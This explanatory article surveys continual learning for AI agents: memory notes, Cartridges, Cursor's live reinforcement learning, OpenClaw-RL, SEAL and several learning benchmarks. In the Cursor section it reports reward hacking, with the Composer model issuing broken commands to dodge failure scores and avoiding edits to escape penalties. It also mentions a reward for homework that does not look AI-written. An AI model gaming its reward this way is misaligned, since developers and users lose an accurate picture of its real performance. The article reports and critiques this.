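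Notes also need revising. ACE, one of the methods compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, keeps a playbook of advice and updates it by adding, keeping or dropping individual entries. Having the model rewrite the whole playbook each time tends to make it shorter and vaguer, and ACE avoids this. If an engineer later fixes the billing tests, the agent can drop the entry about test order and leave the others unchanged.

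The post uses made-up numbers to estimate how long an agent could go on like this. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. If the agent added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

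The post also sketches a way to train models to take better notes. After a task, the model would write memories and documentation, and new copies would use them on further tasks. About 89% of those tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would be unrelated and 1% would be the same task again. The reward would be the copies' combined performance, minus a penalty for long memories. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The author hasn't tried this, and warns that it might produce notes so dense that people struggle to read them, which would remove one of the main safety advantages of notes.

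The main laboratories' products, including Claude Code and ChatGPT, rely on memory stored as notes. Samuel Knoche wrote in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that no frontier model could yet learn through its weights after release. Notes are practical for a company that replaces its models every few months, because the next model can read them. With weight changes, the company would have to train each customer's private changes again into every new model. Serving different weights to each customer also makes it harder to process many requests together.

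### Compressing text into a Cartridge

Loading long notes takes a lot of memory. As a language model reads, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and keeps them in a store called the KV cache, which grows with every token. To process a later token, the layer compares it with all the stored keys and mixes the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text.

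*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces this cache with a much smaller one that is trained in advance. A Cartridge has a fixed number of keys and values, fewer than one pair per token of the text, and training adjusts them while the model's own weights stay frozen. The model first generates many conversations about the text, one section at a time, writing both the questions and the answers. Training then adjusts the Cartridge until the model's predictions with only the Cartridge are close to its predictions with the relevant section in its context window.

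When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a Cartridge only to predict the text, the model could recite the text perfectly but answered other questions about it badly. Cartridges trained with the quizzes matched the quality of having the whole text in the context window while using 38.6 times less memory. Cartridges could also hold texts too long for the window. The researchers compressed a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model that could read only about 130,000 tokens at once. The model translated better with the Cartridge than with as much of the book as would fit in its window.

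Correcting a Cartridge is harder than editing a note. If one Cartridge holds all of a project's records, changing one record means training the whole Cartridge again. Keeping a separate Cartridge for each record avoids that, but then the model must be able to use several together. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that it could, but Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, found that it did poorly in a test with 20 fictional patient records. When the model had only the right patient's Cartridge, it answered 73.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly. With all 20 loaded, it answered 26.0% correctly, below the 37.5% it scored with no records. When the researchers loaded other patients' Cartridges alongside the right one in a quarter of the training examples, the model scored 77.8% with all 20 loaded.

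Compression also loses detail in some kinds of text. On questions about company accounts, which contain many tables, the model scored 66.8% with the original document, 62.7% with a Cartridge half its size and 23.0% with one a hundredth of its size. A single line about test order doesn't need a Cartridge. One would make more sense for an agent keeping the full logs of a year's debugging, though compression might lose the exact error message the agent needed.

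### Cursor's live training

Cursor, the company behind the edit predictor Cursor Tab, is the clearest exception to the laboratories' reliance on notes. It trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They explain that simulated coding tasks can imitate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. Cursor therefore releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of its interactions with users, and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, tests the new version to check that nothing has got significantly worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

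The speed helps training as well as users, because reinforcement learning works best on data from the model being trained. With a short cycle, the model that produced the data is almost the same as the one the company is updating. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a later version, Composer 2.5, has about a trillion parameters and ranked third on an index of coding agents.

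Composer also found ways to get reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued a command in the wrong format, so Composer learned to avoid a low score by issuing a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The proportion of responses that contained an edit fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

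Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training than in simulation, because real users notice when they aren't getting what they want. That is true of some cheating, but the second case is weak evidence for it. The users' reactions fed into the reward that Composer was exploiting, and Cursor's monitoring, rather than the users, caught the problem.

This kind of training is unlikely to teach Composer the order in which to run one project's tests. The rewards are noisy, so the training needs large batches, and a lesson from a single project would be a tiny part of any batch. Composer might instead pick up a general habit, such as checking whether failing tests depend on other tests. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations, where project-specific lessons would make up more of the data.

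### Learning from a user's correction

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using both rewards for how well it did and the explanations users often give of what it should have done. After each action, a second model looks at what happened next, such as a user's reply or an error message. It rates the action several times as good, bad or neutral, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a useful correction, the second model also writes a short hint.

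Suppose the agent runs the billing tests first and the user replies, "You should have run the migration tests before those." The hint would be "run the migration tests before the billing tests". The system then gives the hint to a copy of the agent's model and computes how likely that copy would have been to write each token of the original response. The copy acts as a teacher with the benefit of hindsight, because it has a hint that the agent didn't have when it responded. The self-distillation described earlier works similarly, with an expert's answer in place of the hint.

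At each position in the response, training looks at the few tokens the agent considered most likely, four in the main experiments. Each token v gets a score:

A(v) = w(v) × clip(log p_teacher(v) − log p_agent(v), −C, C)

Here w(v) is the agent's probability for the token, rescaled so that the four add up to 1, and "clip" limits the difference to the range from −C to C. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the agent is choosing which tests to run, and gives "billing" a probability of 0.7, "migration" 0.1 and two other words 0.1 each. With the hint, the teacher gives "billing" 0.1 and "migration" 0.8. The differences in log probability are about −1.95 and 2.08, which clip to −1 and 1 when C is 1. Multiplying these by the agent's probabilities gives scores of −0.7 for "billing" and 0.1 for "migration", so training mainly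 makes the mistake less likely.

The clip stops one surprising hint from causing a huge update. For the same reason, the system writes several candidate hints and chooses the one that keeps the teacher's most likely tokens closest to the agent's. In tests with a larger model, choosing hints at random increased the sessions needed to learn from about 12.5 to 16.1. An inherent limitation of the method is that the hint can't directly make "migration" more likely if that word isn't already among the agent's four most likely.

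Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these preferences in their opening message. The agent counted as having learned a preference once its first response satisfied it in three consecutive sessions. This table gives the average number of sessions this took, both when the three users shared one model and when each had their own. Mem0 and Cognee store memories outside the weights.

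| Method | Where it stores the lesson | Shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | Weights | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | Weights | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | Weights | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | Written memory | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | Written memory | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method learns faster than written memory. That holds when users share a model, but with separate models the difference almost disappears, and for the student alone Mem0 was much faster, taking 13.4 sessions while their method took 19.2. They suggest that the three users' goals reinforce one another in a shared model. Three users also produce more training data than one, which may contribute. They also argue for storing lessons in weights because stored memories take up space in the context window in every later session, while a weight update doesn't.

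The test is narrow because all three preferences are about style and each would fit in a sentence. The student's preference is also a strange thing to reward. The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses it as an example of a deployment that gives an agent poor incentives.

### A model that writes its own training data

Training directly on a short text teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a Wikipedia passage, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before the training. Their system, SEAL, first has the model rewrite the passage into better training material.

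SEAL consists of one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which is a list of some of the passage's implications. SEAL trains a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, and the copy then answers questions about the passage from memory. The outer loop uses the results to teach the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and SEAL trains it to imitate the one that produced the best-performing copy for each passage. SEAL then repeats both loops. For the lesson about test order, a self-edit might say that the migration tests create the billing tables, that the billing tests fail on an empty database, and that a failure there may have nothing to do with the billing code.

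After two rounds of the outer loop, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, up from 39.7% with the self-edits it wrote before the loop. With study material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it reached 46.3%. When it learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%, still the best of the methods tested. In a separate experiment on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose its own training settings, such as how to rotate or flip the examples. Its self-edits led to correct answers in 72.5% of attempts after the outer loop, compared with 20% before. But Zweiger and colleagues had picked only puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

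An agent using this method at work would run into several problems. Judging one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a copy of the model, so judging the 250 self-edits in a round one at a time would take two to three hours. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers, which nobody writes for each bug an agent fixes. Finally, the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

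*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold, but that both SEAL and the paper's own experiments let the model choose only training data and settings. *Nested Learning* (2025) goes further and changes the network itself. Its Hope model has a series of memory blocks that update at different rates, some fast enough to follow the current text and others slowly. This replaces the sharp division between a constantly changing context window and fixed weights with a more gradual range.

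### Which changes in the world need new weights?

These experiments use different tasks, so they can't show which method is best for which job. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same series of tasks. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, change only text. ACE edits its playbook, while GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Four train all the weights, using supervised fine-tuning, self-distillation or reinforcement learning. The other two are Cartridges and a method that changes some weights temporarily for each input. Every method has the same computing budget at each stage, and the researchers retest old tasks after every stage.

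The first experiment covered software tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA raised the score on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it moved on to biology. Repeatedly rewriting instructions can evidently erase earlier lessons, even though the weights never change. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above where they had started. Its teacher in this experiment was the model from the previous stage, which kept the new model close to the old one.

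That same caution was a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers took snapshots of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and asked about facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did best overall because it learned new facts without losing the old ones. Cartridges' scores changed very little on either kind of fact.

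GRPO did badly when the rewards were noisy. The model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall over the following month, and it trained on one year's reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. As training went on, the text-based methods and GRPO got worse at predicting share movements in later years. Self-distillation improved, reaching about 62% accuracy compared with about 50% for guessing, though few later years were left to test by the end of training.

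In the last experiment, which is the most like an agent's job, a browser agent carried out chains of dependent steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success from 0 to 40%. The fine-tuned model learned from a stronger agent's successes instead of its own, so the second result is weaker evidence about learning from experience. Both agents mostly failed at ten-step chains.

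The researchers conclude that text-based methods alone are not enough for most of these changes. Their results support this for the two methods they tested, but both methods put everything they learn into one block of instructions. A memory that stored each fact separately and looked up only the relevant ones should not damage the facts that hadn't changed. The model was also small and answered without reasoning first, so it may have been worse at using notes than deployed models are. The safer conclusion is that gradual trends and new skills are better learned through weight updates, while local facts and procedures, such as the order of a project's tests, work well as notes. An agent could use both. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes MetaClaw, a system that trains a model alongside a growing library of written skills.

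### Can a model learn a new science from its own notes?

Some people think notes have a more basic limit. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, and the discussion below it, distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, as people did when they invented mathematics. He argues that a model with fixed weights can't do the second in an open-ended way, however long its context window. The argument has five steps:

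1. New fields consist of concepts that build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding matrices.
2. A language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, in order. This limits how many steps of understanding can build on one another in a single pass.
3. Understanding a field that is wholly absent from the training data takes more steps than one pass allows.
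4. Writing notes doesn't remove the limit, because the model reads them with the same weights and has only one pass to make sense of them before it writes the next token. Notes about eigenvectors are no more use to it than the textbook was.
5. So the model can't learn the field or extend it unless its weights change.

Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment that nobody has run. Researchers would train a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, put several textbooks on the subject in its context window, and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. A person with the same books would succeed after weeks or months, because her brain would change as she studied. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't save much time.

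The argument depends most on its fourth step. One commenter replied that text carries the results of the last layer back to the first, so each pass can start from what earlier passes worked out. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one doesn't work. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and he doubts any text could teach eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. He accepts that a model can in principle compute anything by writing out the steps, but says it could do so without understanding them. His argument seems plausible for an entire new field, but it is much weaker for a few new ideas that a note can explain in terms the model already knows. Neither side has an experiment that shows where the boundary between these cases lies.

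*When Memories Get Good* argues that most jobs require the right information, which a model can keep in notes. New models arrive every few months and inherit the notes, so improvements in general intelligence can wait for them. The paper adds that people need to change their brains to learn because their working memory holds only about ten things, while a model's context window holds several books.

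The reply is clearly right about the test order, because the agent already understands tests and databases and needs only one more fact. But Byrnes also claims that models do badly in large private codebases whose many parts depend on each other in unusual ways, and working in those is an ordinary job. If an agent needs 500 notes that make sense only together, having them all in its context window may not be enough. So the two sides disagree about ordinary work as well as new sciences.

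Byrnes cited a view among mathematicians that language models, despite their achievements, hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frames. An AI-generated proof that relied on a wholly new construction would be evidence against that view.

The implications of such a proof for Byrnes's argument would depend on whether the model's weights changed along the way. If they stayed fixed, the model would have reached the construction using only its context window and notes, so notes could do more than Byrnes suggests. If the developers trained the model on its own partial results as it worked, the proof would not bear on his claim about context windows, but it would count against his separate belief that a closed system of language models can't invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. Even if the weights stayed fixed, a new construction within an established field takes fewer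 new concepts than a new field does.

When a commenter pointed to one successful AI system for mathematics, Byrnes made the separate objection that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without such a program. But a proof checker can only reject bad ideas, so something else still has to come up with good ones.

Success in mathematics would be weaker evidence that notes are enough for most jobs. Mathematicians publish nearly everything a newcomer needs to know, so a model starts a proof with most of the relevant knowledge already in its weights. A new employee spends most of the first month learning things that nobody has published.

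## Measuring whether an agent learns

Suppose a billing agent and a support agent each work through 500 related tasks. The billing agent solves 60% of its first hundred and 62% of its last hundred, while the support agent goes from 40% to 58%. The billing agent scores higher throughout, but the support agent seems to have learned far more.

That could easily be wrong, because the tasks may have become harder or easier along the way. We can check by rerunning each agent on the same tasks and wiping its memory before each one. Suppose the support agent still climbs from 40% to 55%. Then its later tasks were easier, and memory accounts for only 3 of the 18 points. Suppose the billing agent, without memory, falls from 60% to 50%. Then its later tasks were harder, and memory was worth 12 points by the end. In that case the billing agent learned more, although its score barely changed. *ContinualSkillBench*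 orders its tasks from easiest to hardest, so an agent could learn a good deal there while its score fell.

The control run doesn't rule out a lucky task order. An agent will look like a fast learner if the third task happens to reveal a fact that the next 400 need, even though it would have gained almost nothing had that task come last. So the tester should also shuffle the tasks several times and average the gains. When the order matters to the job, as when a company reorganises its database halfway through, the tester can shuffle the tasks only within each stage.

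Parth Asawa, who led the work on one of the main benchmarks in this area, argued in a talk for AI Engineer (2026) that buyers should consider an agent's final score, gain and cost together, because a strong agent that learns nothing may still do better work than a weak one that learns quickly.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define an agent's gain as its score with memory minus the score of the same system without memory on the same tasks. To compare gains across different kinds of work, they divide by the room for improvement:

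normalised gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

For example, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 out of 1 on questions about a database with memory, and 0.21 without it. Its normalised gain was 44%, meaning that memory gave it 44% of the possible improvement over its score without memory.

The benchmark has six series of tasks. The tasks in each series share something that a model can't know from its training and has to discover while working on them.

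| Series | What the tasks share | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 database questions | Odd table names and formats, some of which change after question 20 | Correct answers after few trial queries |
| 19 bug fixes | Two Python libraries, one after the other | Working fixes in few steps |
| 90 radio scans | The same 13 channels, which can fall silent for long periods | Reporting every channel, including silent ones |
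| 20 medical reports | Causes of survival in a fictional disease, spread over five biased studies | Accurate survival estimates for 36 groups of patients |
| 120 poker hands | Three types of opponent with fixed habits, two of which return | Profit |
| 12 sales forecasts | Growth patterns across three shops, with one shop's figures visible each year | Accurate five-year forecasts |

Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times, reshuffling the tasks within each stage where the series allowed it. The simplest memory they tested kept the whole history in the context window. Other systems had the model maintain a notepad, or used the memory systems Mem0 and ACE. This table shows some of the results, averaged over the six series. The score column measures performance with memory on a scale where GPT-5.4 without memory gets 0% and the best possible result is 100%.

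| Model | Form of memory | Normalised gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 25.4% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems, but this doesn't hold for every model they tested. GPT-5.4 gained as much with Mem0 as with its whole history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad. The series are also short. An agent can keep 12 forecasts or 40 database questions in its context window, but not several years of work. The result does count against ACE, which cost about $63 per run, twice as much as Sonnet with its whole history, and produced a third of the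 gain.

Agents sometimes did worse with memory. In poker, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) without memory and only 115 with a notepad. Part of this difference may be luck, because the researchers ran the memory-off control only once for each system and series. GPT-5.4's winnings without memory ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds across four set-ups that should play almost identically with memory off. The published margins of error for gains don't account for this variation, so small differences between systems are unreliable.

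Memory helped more reliably in *SCLATE* (2026), which put ten models through 346 rounds of a test adapted from MetaClaw. Agents scored higher with every form of memory than with none. But adding a separate memory system to the agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### Stubborn, fickle and forgetful agents

In the database series, agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback that their answers were incorrect. In the sales series, by contrast, an agent changed its beliefs on little evidence. After a forecast that scored 0.945, it decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. That forecast scored 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated demand for the same bed frame, and predicted that sales would grow by about 16% a year, to 580 in 2040. Both scores were high and almost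 equal, and each covered all the agent's predictions, so they were weak evidence about any one product.

Telling agents to revise their beliefs more readily would therefore help with the database but make the forecasts worse. An agent needs some sense of how much evidence a result provides.

Another agent had useful information but didn't apply it. By the 15th medical report, it had seen data from several studies that together covered most of the traits defining the 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the traits for 28 of those groups. Instead of using the earlier studies, the agent decided that these groups didn't apply, gave all 28 the same survival estimates, and scored almost nothing.

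Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first task of a new stage, when the agent has only older lessons to rely on. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining tasks, after the agent has some experience of the stage. Plasticity in this sense is a property of the whole agent, unlike the loss of plasticity that researchers measure inside a network. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable gains but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same stage.

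### Why a list of unrelated tasks is a poor test

Giving an agent the tasks of an existing benchmark one after another would take less work, but the agent would learn little from one task that helps with the next, because designers of ordinary benchmarks try to make the tasks independent. Suppose an agent without memory solves 60% of 100 tasks, and only five of the tasks depend on earlier ones. It would solve about three of those five anyway, so even a perfect memory would add only about two points. Chance alone can easily move the score by five points. If 80 tasks depended on earlier ones, a perfect memory could add about 32 points, and the tester could tell it from a poor one.

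*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of task series in coding, online research and language reasoning. In a compositional series, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or procedures that later tasks can reuse. For example, an agent might write a function that parses dates and later need it to sort invoices. A naive series doesn't guarantee that later tasks can reuse earlier work.

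The evaluation has three parts. The agent's gains on its first pass through a series of tasks show its plasticity, or how well it picks up and uses new lessons. A second pass tests stability, or whether lessons from early tasks remain usable after the agent has stored many later ones. Tasks from outside the series test generalisation.

Shu and colleagues compared several designs for written memory, including their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable. The designs differed little on the naive series and more clearly on the compositional series, mainly in plasticity. On naive series and on outside tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse.

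A tester needs both kinds of series. A compositional series shows whether a memory can help when there is something to reuse, and a naive one shows whether it hurts performance when there isn't. An ordinary job will involve a mixture, so a good result on a series designed for reuse may overstate how much an agent's memory will help in practice.

### Continual-ARC and the returning task

An agent tested twice on the same tasks can do well the second time by storing the answers, without having learned how to solve the tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) avoids this by using puzzles in which the agent must transform a grid of coloured squares according to a hidden rule. A program generates a new grid each time a rule is repeated, so the agent can reuse its understanding of the rule but not its old answers.

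The main series has 25 rules and 200 puzzles, with eight puzzles for each rule. About four rules are in use at any time. Each rule is used for about three puzzles, then left out for about 30 before it can return. The agent can ask to see up to eight examples of the rule in each puzzle, and it loses one point for each example and each wrong answer. Eight wrong answers end the puzzle, and the agent loses 16 points for a failure, however it happened. An agent that remembers a rule should solve the puzzle at once and lose no points.

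The control here is a copy of the agent whose memory is wiped before every puzzle. Lenton and colleagues measure the share of possible learning that an agent achieves:

L = (control's cost − agent's cost) / (control's cost − cost with perfect memory)

An agent with perfect memory uses as much of its budget as the control the first time each rule appears, and none afterwards. If the control used 40% of its budget on every puzzle, an agent with perfect memory would average 5%, because it would use that 40% on only one appearance in eight. An agent that averaged 26% would have L = (40 − 26)/(40 − 5) = 0.4. An agent that does worse than its own control has a negative L.

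After the series, the researchers freeze the agent and give it new puzzles with familiar rules, then 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The table shows how much less the model Qwen3.5-9B spent on these tests than its control.

| How Qwen3.5-9B learned | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Automatic storage of paid-for examples | 37% | −1% |
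| A stored program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Weight updates | 57% | 29% |

Notes did no better with most of the other models and scaffolds. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, saved 25% on familiar rules with its own notes, compared with 44% when a simple program stored the examples. The model had written down every rule, but the scaffold showed it only six notes per puzzle and selected them before there was any information about which rule was coming. The model saw the right note on 40 of the 154 occasions when a rule returned. With GPT-6 Luna, one scaffold kept only notes that the model marked for use in later sessions, and the model never marked any. Another scaffold loaded the model's notes every time, but they contained only general advice.

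When Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it and store it, GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules in all three scaffolds. So the agents could learn through written memory, but mostly didn't store the right things unless told what to store. Even with these instructions, no scaffold produced a measurable saving on new rules.

The weight updates worked impressively well, but Qwen had a lot of help from a teacher model, GLM-5.3 Flash. As Qwen worked, the teacher gave its own responses to the same situations, using expert instructions that Qwen couldn't see. Training adjusted a small set of added weights to imitate those responses. Some of the improvement came from learning to operate the scaffold, which had been holding Qwen back. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 puzzles with new rules inside the scaffold and 31 in a simpler set-up. After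 training it solved about 50, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. Reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which didn't use the teacher, failed. Every system also received the puzzles in the same order, which could have favoured some methods over others.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The rules behind the grid puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game with several levels and no instructions. The agent has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%.

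By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's results of 4 December, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%. In the same results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% on the standard set-up and 97.5% with an adapted one.

These scores show that models can learn quickly within a session. In September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand.

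Memory within the session makes a large difference to scores. In the standard set-up for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep during a game. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With these settings, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

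But the test doesn't require an agent to remember anything from one game to the next. Scores rose from under 1% to 100% because companies released new models and changed the software around them, not because any single agent learned on the job. To measure persistent learning, a tester could have an agent play 20 games, then give it new levels of the third game and see whether it needs fewer actions than a copy with no memory of the earlier games. Lenton and colleagues mention a scaffold that keeps notes on each game between runs and has mastered the public games. Nobody has tested it on other games, and its notes could be little more than lists of winning moves.

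## What makes learning self-initiated

In the Continual-ARC puzzles, most agents stored useful lessons only when the researchers told them what to store. In self-initiated learning, the agent makes such decisions itself.

Learning involves six separate decisions: noticing a gap, choosing what to learn, finding data or a teacher, choosing a method, judging success and stopping. An agent can make some of them while engineers or fixed code make the rest. A bookkeeper whose firm has switched to new software might make all six herself. She notices that she can't produce the quarterly tax return in it, and decides to learn the tax module and leave payroll for later. She finds a manual and a colleague who knows the program, and chooses to practise on last year's figures. She judges her success by comparing the result with last year's return, and stops when the two match.

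The table sorts seven systems by who makes these decisions. STaR (2022) trains a model on its own successful reasoning, and Voyager (2023) is an agent that plays Minecraft. Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar analyse both in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025). CML is a chatbot that carries out commands, and GenericAgent automates work on a user's computer.

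| System | What the agent decides | What people or fixed code decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | Nothing | Everything, from the choice of data to the release |
| STaR | What reasoning to try on each question | The questions, their answers and the training method |
| SEAL | What training text to write about a passage | Which passages to learn, and the questions that test the result |
| Claude Code's auto memory | What is worth noting | That lessons take the form of notes |
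| CML | That it has failed to understand a command, and what to ask | What counts as failure and how to store the lesson |
| Voyager | Which skill to try next, given what it can already do | The learning loop, which is the same for every skill |
| GenericAgent | What to explore, how to test it and what to keep | When to start, how to score ideas and what is off limits |

The systems can't be neatly ranked by how self-initiated their learning is. STaR's model generates its own training data without noticing a gap, while CML notices gaps but stores every lesson the same way. Noticing the gap and judging success probably matter most. An agent that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to start learning, and one that misjudges its success will keep false lessons even if it makes the other decisions well.

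### Retraining, active learning and autonomy

A company may fully automate the monthly retraining of its model, but the updates follow a fixed schedule and engineers choose the data. Active learning gives the model a little more control by letting it help choose its data. Given 10,000 unlabelled X-rays, for example, a model might select the 200 it is least certain about for a radiologist to label. Someone else still decided that it should learn to read X-rays and supplied the images. Automated machine learning lets software choose the method. The software tries out network designs and training settings, and keeps whichever score best on a task and a measure that a person set.

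Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI Autonomy* that a robot learning new words from a person in conversation isn't initiating its own learning either, because the teacher decides what to teach and how.

Self-initiated learning is different from autonomy in doing tasks, though the two are easy to confuse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) formalizes the usual setup for a language agent. At each step, the agent picks an action from a distribution that depends on its history and a given goal. It gets a reward of 1 if its actions reach the goal and 0 if they don't. Finding out what an unfamiliar command does therefore brings no reward unless the current task needs it, and the paper treats autonomous exploration as a separate kind of interaction. An agent can thus work unsupervised for a day without learning anything that lasts. Self-initiated learning also doesn't require autonomy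 in tasks, since even a simple chatbot that does only the tasks users give it can initiate its own learning.

### A hotel robot meets a new guest

Bing Liu and colleagues built the most detailed framework for self-initiated learning around a robot that greets hotel guests. The first version appears in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), which starts with the assumption behind most machine learning that everything a system encounters in use belongs to a category it saw in training. An open-world learner can detect and learn things that fit no known category, but people supply the labels and engineers start the update. A self-initiated learner starts the update itself after deployment, without an engineer.

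The 2022 version adds separate modules for relevance and risk. Suppose the robot knows three guests, and a man it has never seen walks into the lobby.

1. **Detect novelty.** The robot compares the man's face with what it has stored about each guest. Its novelty score is the smallest of these differences: novelty(x) = minᵢ μ(h(x), h(Dᵢ)), where h is the robot's internal representation, Dᵢ is its data on guest i and μ measures the difference. If the differences are 8, 5 and 6, the score is 5. With a threshold of 4, the man is new.
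2. **Characterise it.** The robot uses what it already knows to describe what it has seen. A person with luggage is probably a guest. A person without luggage is irrelevant to its job, and so is a new armchair, however unfamiliar.
3. **Adapt.** Each description has a matching response. The robot welcomes a guest and asks his name, but if the newcomer looks like a dog, it alerts a hotel employee.
4. **Assess risk.** Greeting a regular guest as a stranger could cost the hotel a bad review. When the robot can't tell what it is looking at, it falls back on a low-risk default, such as doing nothing. A self-driving car's default would be to slow down or stop.
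5. **Obtain correct labels.** The man says that his name is David. The robot takes several pictures of him and labels them "David".
6. **Learn incrementally.** The robot trains on the pictures without retraining on its earlier guests, and greets David by name next time.

Something can also be novel because of where it appears. A robot that recognizes both deer and city streets should still treat a deer in a crowded street as novel.

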